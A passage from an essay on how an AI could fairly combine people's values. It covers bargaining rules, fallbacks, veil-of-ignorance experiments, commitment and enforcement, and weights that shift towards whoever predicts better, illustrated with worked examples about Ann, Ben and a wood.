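The shortfall is the total number of units, across both people, by which proud people's shares fall below the value they place on having no deal. With a limit of 0, everyone gets 50 units, so each proud person falls 10 short. With a limit of 20, proud people fall 10 short only if both people are proud. With no limit, two proud people reach no agreement, which both prefer.

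To choose between these settings, the designer has to say how many units of shortfall are worth accepting to remove one unit of gain. Call this number λ, and choose the setting with the lowest value of

shortfall + λ × gain.

The designer should set no limit if λ is below 0.01, a limit of 20 if λ is between 0.01 and 0.18, and a limit of 0 if λ is above 0.18. A designer who thinks people can easily change their values, or train their children to hold different ones, should use a high λ.

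The example also shows how someone could exploit a population estimate. If 30% of people were proud instead of 10%, the upper threshold would rise from 0.18 to 0.42. A designer with a λ of 0.3 would then raise the limit from 0 to 20, because a limit of 0 would disappoint so many people. If a movement had caused this increase by making its members proud before the survey, it would have changed the rules to reward pride.

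### What people choose when they do not know their position

Interchangeability determines the weights, but not the fallback or the rule for combining values. Real people could help choose those two without knowing how the choice would affect them, and several experiments suggest what they might prefer.

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) asked groups of students in Canada, Poland and the United States to agree on a principle for distributing income. In most of the experiments, participants learned their randomly assigned income class only after the group had chosen. Of 81 groups, 78% chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Participants said in discussion that nobody should starve but that hard work should still pay. The average minimum at each North American site was between $10,000 and $11,300 a year, just above the hypothetical poverty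 line, while in Poland it was nearly $20,000.

This supports a guaranteed minimum of resources, like the one suggested earlier to replace the veto. It is weaker evidence for any particular level of the minimum, because the groups differed widely on that. Frohlich and Oppenheimer acknowledge that their participants still knew their own talents and tastes, and one participant's argument relied on expecting to be "making a hell of a lot of money" later in life.

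Other experiments found that a veil makes people more utilitarian. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) report seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. Some participants imagined not knowing which of the affected people they would be. They later made more utilitarian choices in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a policy decision about self-driving cars, and were more likely to give real money to the more effective of two charities.

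During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people who should get a scarce ventilator (*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*). Older participants usually opposed favouring younger patients, but supported it when they imagined not knowing their own age. The finding held in samples of 414 and 1,276 people.

The closest experiment to the design of an AI is by Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. Across five studies, 2,508 people did a tree-harvesting task, each in a group of four with an AI assistant. The other three players were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Some positions had many more trees than others. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off players or harvest as many trees as possible,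 which meant helping those who already had the most. Half the participants learned their position before choosing and half afterwards.

The odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil in the first study, and between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high in the next three. In the fifth study, which labelled the principles only "A" and "B", the veil had no significant effect. The wording of a choice may therefore matter as much as the veil, which would be a problem for asking the public to choose something as technical as a fallback.

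Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new position and asked them to choose again. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that choice when it was against their interest, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. People who had chosen the largest harvest were no more likely to keep that choice if they had made it behind the veil (29% against 33%). A veil may therefore stabilize some agreements more than others.

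People's choices behind a veil depended on the options the experimenters offered, so these results do not show that people there agree with either Rawls or Harsanyi. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, and note that it would be worth testing a mixture of a minimum and a high average, like the one most groups chose in the income experiments.

None of these experiments compared a bargain with a sum. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) made that comparison in *Intuitions of Compromise*, though without a veil. They asked people in the United States which of three health proposals was the best compromise between three groups of equal size. In one case, a proposal saved the groups $1, $101 and $101 on the average medical visit, and another saved each group $51. The first has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has a much higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

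When the two rules disagreed, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. When people had charts to help them compare the proposals, 145 to 165 answers matched the product and 24 to 38 matched the sum. People also preferred the product to rules that maximised the lowest benefit or subtracted a penalty for inequality. But the two rules rarely disagreed in existing collections of moral dilemmas. They differed in about 1.5% of nearly 99,000 cases in one collection and 0.7% of 12,600 in another.

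This is encouraging for the Nash rule, but Moore and colleagues measured every benefit in the same units for each group and asked about things everyone wants. Participants did not have to compare a believer's utility with a heretic's, or say what should happen if talks failed. The veil experiments are also limited, because they hid people's positions but not their values, and participants could not gain by changing their values. A closer test would be to tell half the participants, months in advance, how an AI would settle a dispute they cared about, and then measure whether their values had moved in the direction that would get them a better outcome.

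## Committing to the result once values are known

Suppose a designer fixes the rule for a bargain in January, and the AI reads everyone's values in June and carries out the result in December. What Ben can gain by changing his values depends on when he changes them.

| When Ben changes his values | What he can gain | Does the June reading stop him? |
|---|---|---|
| Before January | The gain under whatever rule he expects, and perhaps some influence over the rule | No |
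| January to June | The full gain, since he knows the rule | No |
| June to December | Only what he can get by having the result reopened | Yes, unless someone reopens it |

In the original division of 100 units, Ben gained 20 by coming to value no deal at 40 units. If he must act before January, and thinks there is only a one in four chance that the designer will choose a rule that counts such feelings, his expected gain is 5 units. That may still be enough to motivate a movement that can easily teach its members pride.

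If the designer fixes the rule in January and the AI records everyone's values in June, people know the rule for five months before their values are recorded, so the designer should keep this interval short. In a week, few adults could sincerely adopt new values to suit the rule, and no parents could raise a child to hold them. The designer could also reverse the order, so that the AI records everyone's values in January and seals the record until the designer has fixed the rule in June. Nobody could then tailor their values to the rule, and the designer would still choose the rule without seeing the record. But this works only once, because after the first bargain everyone would know what kind of rule to expect in the next.

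From June onwards the AI works from a snapshot. If Ben becomes prouder after that, he still gets the share that his June values gave him. The drawback is that the AI may act on values people no longer hold. This hardly matters over six months, but an AI that used the same snapshot for 50 years would mostly be serving people who had died or changed their minds. If it took a new snapshot every ten years, parents would have ten years to prepare for the next one. A snapshot also does nothing about values people cultivated before it was taken, or about who is on the list.

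### Why people would want to reopen the result

The rules that do most to stop people gaining from extreme values can be the hardest to stick to. A random dictatorship is strategy-proof, but in the case of the wood, Ann and Ben would both be better off felling half the trees than leaving the decision to a draw. So once they know each other's values, both would want to cancel the draw.

Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) describe a similar problem in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*. In their example, everyone may reject a rule even though it is efficient among those that satisfy the incentive constraints. They call a rule durable if it can resist such unanimous rejection, and they prove that efficient durable rules exist.

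Letting Ann and Ben replace the draw seems harmless, since both of them gain. But the draw then becomes a fallback, which again rewards malice. Suppose Ben acquires a slight preference for shutting Ann out of the wood altogether, which she would rate at −10. If the draw is final, this gains him nothing by his original values. If they can bargain before the draw, with equal weights and no lotteries among the possible agreements, it gains him 3:

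| Ben's values | Draw's value to Ann | Draw's value to Ben | Agreement | Worth to original Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.5 | 6.5 | Fell half | 7 |
| Would shut Ann out | −0.5 | 6.5 | Fell none | 10 |

Holmstrom and Myerson's theorem may not offer a way to stop this bargaining, because it applies when each person knows something the others don't, and that would no longer be true if the AI announced what it had read. The AI could instead keep everyone's values secret and make the draw at once. If Ann won, she would get 9 and have no reason to settle for 7. But neighbours often know each other's views already, and Ann and Ben could privately promise that whoever won would ask to fell half.

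A Nash bargain is less exposed to this problem. No other plan is better for everybody by the values the AI has read, so somebody will always object to a change. If people's values later shifted so much that everyone wanted a different plan, the AI could probably allow it. Ann would then be bargaining from a specific outcome, felling half the trees, which is worth 7 to her no matter how much Ben wants to shut her out.

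More often, only the people who did badly will want to reopen a result. Rawls called this sort of pressure the strains of commitment. In a passage quoted in Waldron's *The strains of commitment* (2015), he requires the parties to be able to honour their agreement "even should the worst possibilities prove to be the case". Waldron notes that, on some readings, this requirement is central to Rawls's argument against average utilitarianism, which may require some people to lose their liberty or live in poverty so that others can gain more.

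A powerful AI would weaken this argument in one respect, because it could enforce agreements that people would never keep voluntarily. A chooser who expected perfect enforcement might accept a rule with a higher average outcome but much worse losses, as Binmore's parties did when their agreement was binding. But Rawls also wanted people to agree in good faith, which they cannot do if they already expect to want to break their word. Until the AI is beyond anyone's control, its developers also decide whether it follows the rule, and the losers can pressure them. This is another reason to guarantee everyone a minimum of resources and protection from interference, since losers who keep both have less cause to press for changes.

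### Whether anyone is really behind a veil

The people who build an AI already know what they value. This matters little for the weights if they are equal, because the designers can't adjust them in their own favour. They have more freedom when choosing the fallback or deciding which preferences to ignore. For example, a designer who wanted to save the wood could propose a fallback in which nobody may fell trees without an agreement. That sounds neutral, but Ben could then get everything he wants by refusing to bargain.

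Rawls's veil is imaginary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the original position as a point of view that people are to adopt in their reasoning by imagining themselves in it. An AI's designer could tell it to reason the same way, but imagined ignorance gives people different reasons to accept the result than real uncertainty does.

In *The Original Position* (1973), Dworkin distinguished actual agreements from hypothetical ones. If a group had actually agreed in advance on how to settle its disputes, that would be a powerful argument for settling them that way, whatever people's reasons for agreeing. An agreement that people would have made, but didn't, does not bind them in the same way. For example, Ben might have bought fire insurance from Ann last year if she had offered it, but she cannot charge him the premium now.

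Someone who does badly under a hypothetical agreement is left with an argument about fairness. Ben can be sure that nobody set his weight with his values in mind and that Ann got the same terms. This may satisfy him if he already believes the terms should not depend on whose values are at stake. But if he believes his values are right and Ann's are wrong, he may think ignoring values when setting weights is like ignoring medical training when choosing a doctor.

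Ann can say the same about Ben's values, so neither can give the other a good reason to accept less than equal terms. But equal terms are then a truce, and a movement that expected to win without one would have little reason to agree.

Some of the uncertainty is real, however. Nobody knows which disputes the AI will have to settle, or what their grandchildren will value. Under CEV, people don't know what they would want after learning more and thinking longer. If Ben might turn out not to care about trees, he has a selfish reason to want fair treatment for others who don't. The more he expects extrapolation to change his convictions, the stronger this reason is, so it will have the least effect on fanatics who are certain they are right.

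Designers can also check whether an AI told to ignore values does so. They could describe Ann and Ben to it twice, swapping their values the second time, and ask it each time to set the weights and fallback. If the answers differ, something about the values influenced them. The test requires no access to the AI's reasoning, but passing it does not show that the settings are fair, since an AI could propose the same biased fallback both times.

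### Agreements made under real uncertainty

Economists have studied whether people can reach better agreements by committing early. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, examines how the timing of a commitment interacts with people's private information. Some agreements are possible only while people are uncertain. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from a fire insurance contract only if they sign it before the house burns down.

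Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026) applies this to an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast AI progress. In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

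Without a deal, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as it would get from 100 units for certain. An even split would guarantee each 5,000 units.

As one side becomes more likely to win, it demands more. A side whose chance of winning is p will accept no less than 10^(4p) units:

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the other would accept | Units left over |
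|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 3 | 6,000 |
| 95% | 6,300 | 2 | 3,700 |
| 99% | 9,100 | 1 | 880 |

Both sides would accept an even split only while each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Some deal is possible at any odds short of certainty, but it becomes more unequal as the odds become more lopsided. Waiting also reduces the amount left over, on average. If the odds are even today but will be 90 to 10 in one direction or the other next year, that amount will fall from 9,800 units to about 6,000.

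Forethought suggests that early deals would leave power less concentrated, but it sees a serious case for waiting. People might make enormous, irreversible decisions before they were wise enough, and later realise that their reasoning was poor even given what they knew at the time. In the 1990s, for example, Russia gave all its citizens vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most sold them almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests safeguards such as testing whether people understand a deal, limiting how much of their future resources they can commit (perhaps to 10%), and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

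The agreement would also be hard to enforce. A country that became confident of winning would have a strong reason to break it, and no higher authority could stop that country. Private deals could rely on courts, but courts often refuse to enforce promises of income that a person may never receive.

The analysis concerns uncertainty about power and facts more than about values. The two countries know what they want but not which of them will get it. Forethought calls the veil in such deals partial, and the comparison with uncertainty about values is looser still. The closest case it considers is a deal between Ava and Ben (not the Ben of the earlier examples). Ava would be strongly motivated to do good if there turned out to be objective moral facts, while Ben's motivation does not depend on this. Ava could receive resources if such facts existed and give resources to Ben if they didn't.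 Even in this case, both know what motivates them.

The table still suggests why a veil over values would be hard to impose late. A movement that knows it has the support of 95% of the population and expects to control the AI is in much the same position as a country with a 95% chance of winning, so it will not accept equal terms merely because it would have accepted them earlier.

### Binding the AI and its developer

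An AI that reads values will learn things that make the original rule look worse. The economist Hannu Vartiainen writes in an unfinished draft on designing rules without commitment that as people reveal information, another rule may become more attractive than the original, which tempts the planner to switch. Columbia Business School's *How can economic mechanisms remain effective in a world of constant change?* gives the example of a ride-sharing company. Under fixed rules, the company would keep its original pricing strategy whatever it learned about how much a particular customer was willing to pay, but real companies have a clear incentive to use that information.

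An updateless AI would not itself face this temptation. In December, it would still follow the policy that looked best in January, before it knew anyone's values. A policy of giving in to Ben's pride would have encouraged people to become proud, so the AI would probably refuse.

This has several weaknesses. The January standpoint contains less information, and the AI may have had less time to think when it chose its policy. An updateless AI can also neglect what people turn out to value, as Demski's example of puppies and rainbows showed. And Ben might commit before the AI does. If he was already proud in January and the AI knew it, accommodating him might have been part of the best policy. To avoid this, the AI would have to reason from a state of ignorance that it was never in, and whoever built it would have to specify that state.

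Philosophers and AI researchers are still developing the theory of updateless choice. There is no established way to train a model to follow it reliably, or to confirm that a model does.

Publishing the rule is much easier. A developer can release the weights, the fallback and the program that computes the bargain, so that anyone can run it. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a sealed record of values, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. These tools already exist, but they would not show whether the AI had read people's values correctly, since researchers cannot yet trace everything a large model does.

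Publishing the rule also does not stop a developer from replacing it. Developers do revise their commitments. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

An outside body could help if it could prevent changes as well as inspect. Forethought considers two arrangements for rival countries. Each country could hand some decisions to AI systems that would penalise it for breaking the agreement, while the other side inspected those systems. Or the countries could jointly build an AI-run enforcer that neither controlled. Forethought thinks both sides might be able to verify the motives of a jointly designed AI, but acknowledges that verifying a rival's system could be difficult. Today's closest equivalents are courts, escrow services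 and arms control inspections, and none can check whether an AI is following a bargaining rule.

Nearly every long-lasting agreement needs some way to change, so the designer also has to decide what counts as a reason for reopening it. One option is a fixed review date. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. But as a review approaches, each side has an incentive to strengthen its position, and a movement could do this by making its members harder to satisfy.

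A better test may be Forethought's suggestion for cancelling deals, which is whether someone made a serious mistake given what they could have known at the time. If the designer had overlooked that a random dictatorship rewards malice, that would be a reason to reopen the rule. Ben's discovery that the rule did not favour his values would not be a reason, because everyone knew in January that somebody would be disappointed. Whoever judged these claims would need to be independent of both the developer and the claimants. Courts similarly set aside contracts for mistake or duress, but only in extreme cases.

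### When weights follow predictions

People's influence may change over time even if the AI never breaks its commitment. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* showed that when people hold different beliefs, efficient weights shift towards whoever predicts events better. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) prove the same result in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and test it in a simulation.

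In their shared example, adapted here to Ann and Ben, a robot will find a cake and decide who gets it. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half is worth 20. Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Ben thinks these chances are reversed, and neither can persuade the other.

If the robot gives each person's expected utility a fixed weight of one half, it always splits the cake, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake is worth 30 to the person who gets it. Each person then gets 20. Suppose the robot instead gives Ann the whole cake if it looks red and Ben the whole cake if it looks green. Each is 90% confident of getting the cake, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet to the split, and no fixed weights can give both of them an expected utility that high.

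The robot can carry out the bet by multiplying each person's weight by the probability they gave to what it then observed. If wᵢ is person i's starting weight and Pᵢ(o) is the probability they gave to the observations o, their effective weight becomes

wᵢPᵢ(o) / (w₁P₁(o) + w₂P₂(o) + … + wₙPₙ(o)).

After one red cake, Ann's weight is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9. Giving her the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives her all of it. The next table shows how quickly her weight rises if she keeps being right and the observations are independent.

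| Correct predictions by Ann | They disagree 60% to 40% | They disagree 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | 69% | 99% |
| 5 | 88% | Over 99.99% |

The same thing happens under a Nash bargain over the whole plan, which uses exponents instead of weights in a sum. With equal exponents and nothing for either if talks fail, the bet has a product of 27 × 27 = 729, compared with 400 for always splitting the cake. The exponents set behind the veil have not changed. They give Ann and Ben equal terms when they agree to the plan, but do not guarantee equal influence afterwards.

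Ann's values now decide nearly everything because she was right about the colour of a cake, which doesn't make her values better. Since the shift depends on predictions, Ben has no reason to become prouder or crueller. But both of them have a reason to influence what the robot sees, for instance by tinting the cake. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* also warns that people may misstate their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement, and it leaves the problem of designing incentives for honesty to future work.

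The simulation by Desai and colleagues shows how someone can lose such a bet. An agent moves around a grid with two goals, each valued by a different person. The first person believes that every move succeeds, and the second that each has a 20% chance of failing. When every move did succeed, the agent first headed for the second person's goal, then turned towards the first person's after eight successes. Those successes had made the first person's beliefs about six times as likely relative to the second's. The second person would have remained optimistic until the agent turned, when their prospects collapsed. In another run, the first move failed. The first person had thought this impossible, so their weight fell permanently to zero.

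Desai and colleagues recognise that people in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The strain could be severe if a religious movement lost almost all its influence because a prophecy failed. Its members might have accepted the bet only because they were certain of winning.

An AI could avoid much of this by giving everyone the same evidence before they agree to a plan, which would leave them less to disagree about. Extrapolation under CEV might have the same effect. For disagreements that remain, a minimum weight would not be enough to protect the loser, because with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the robot still gives Ann the whole cake. A guaranteed minimum of resources would work, but it limits what people can gain from betting. If Ann and Ben were each sure of half the cake, they would have nothing to bet with, and both would be back to 20.
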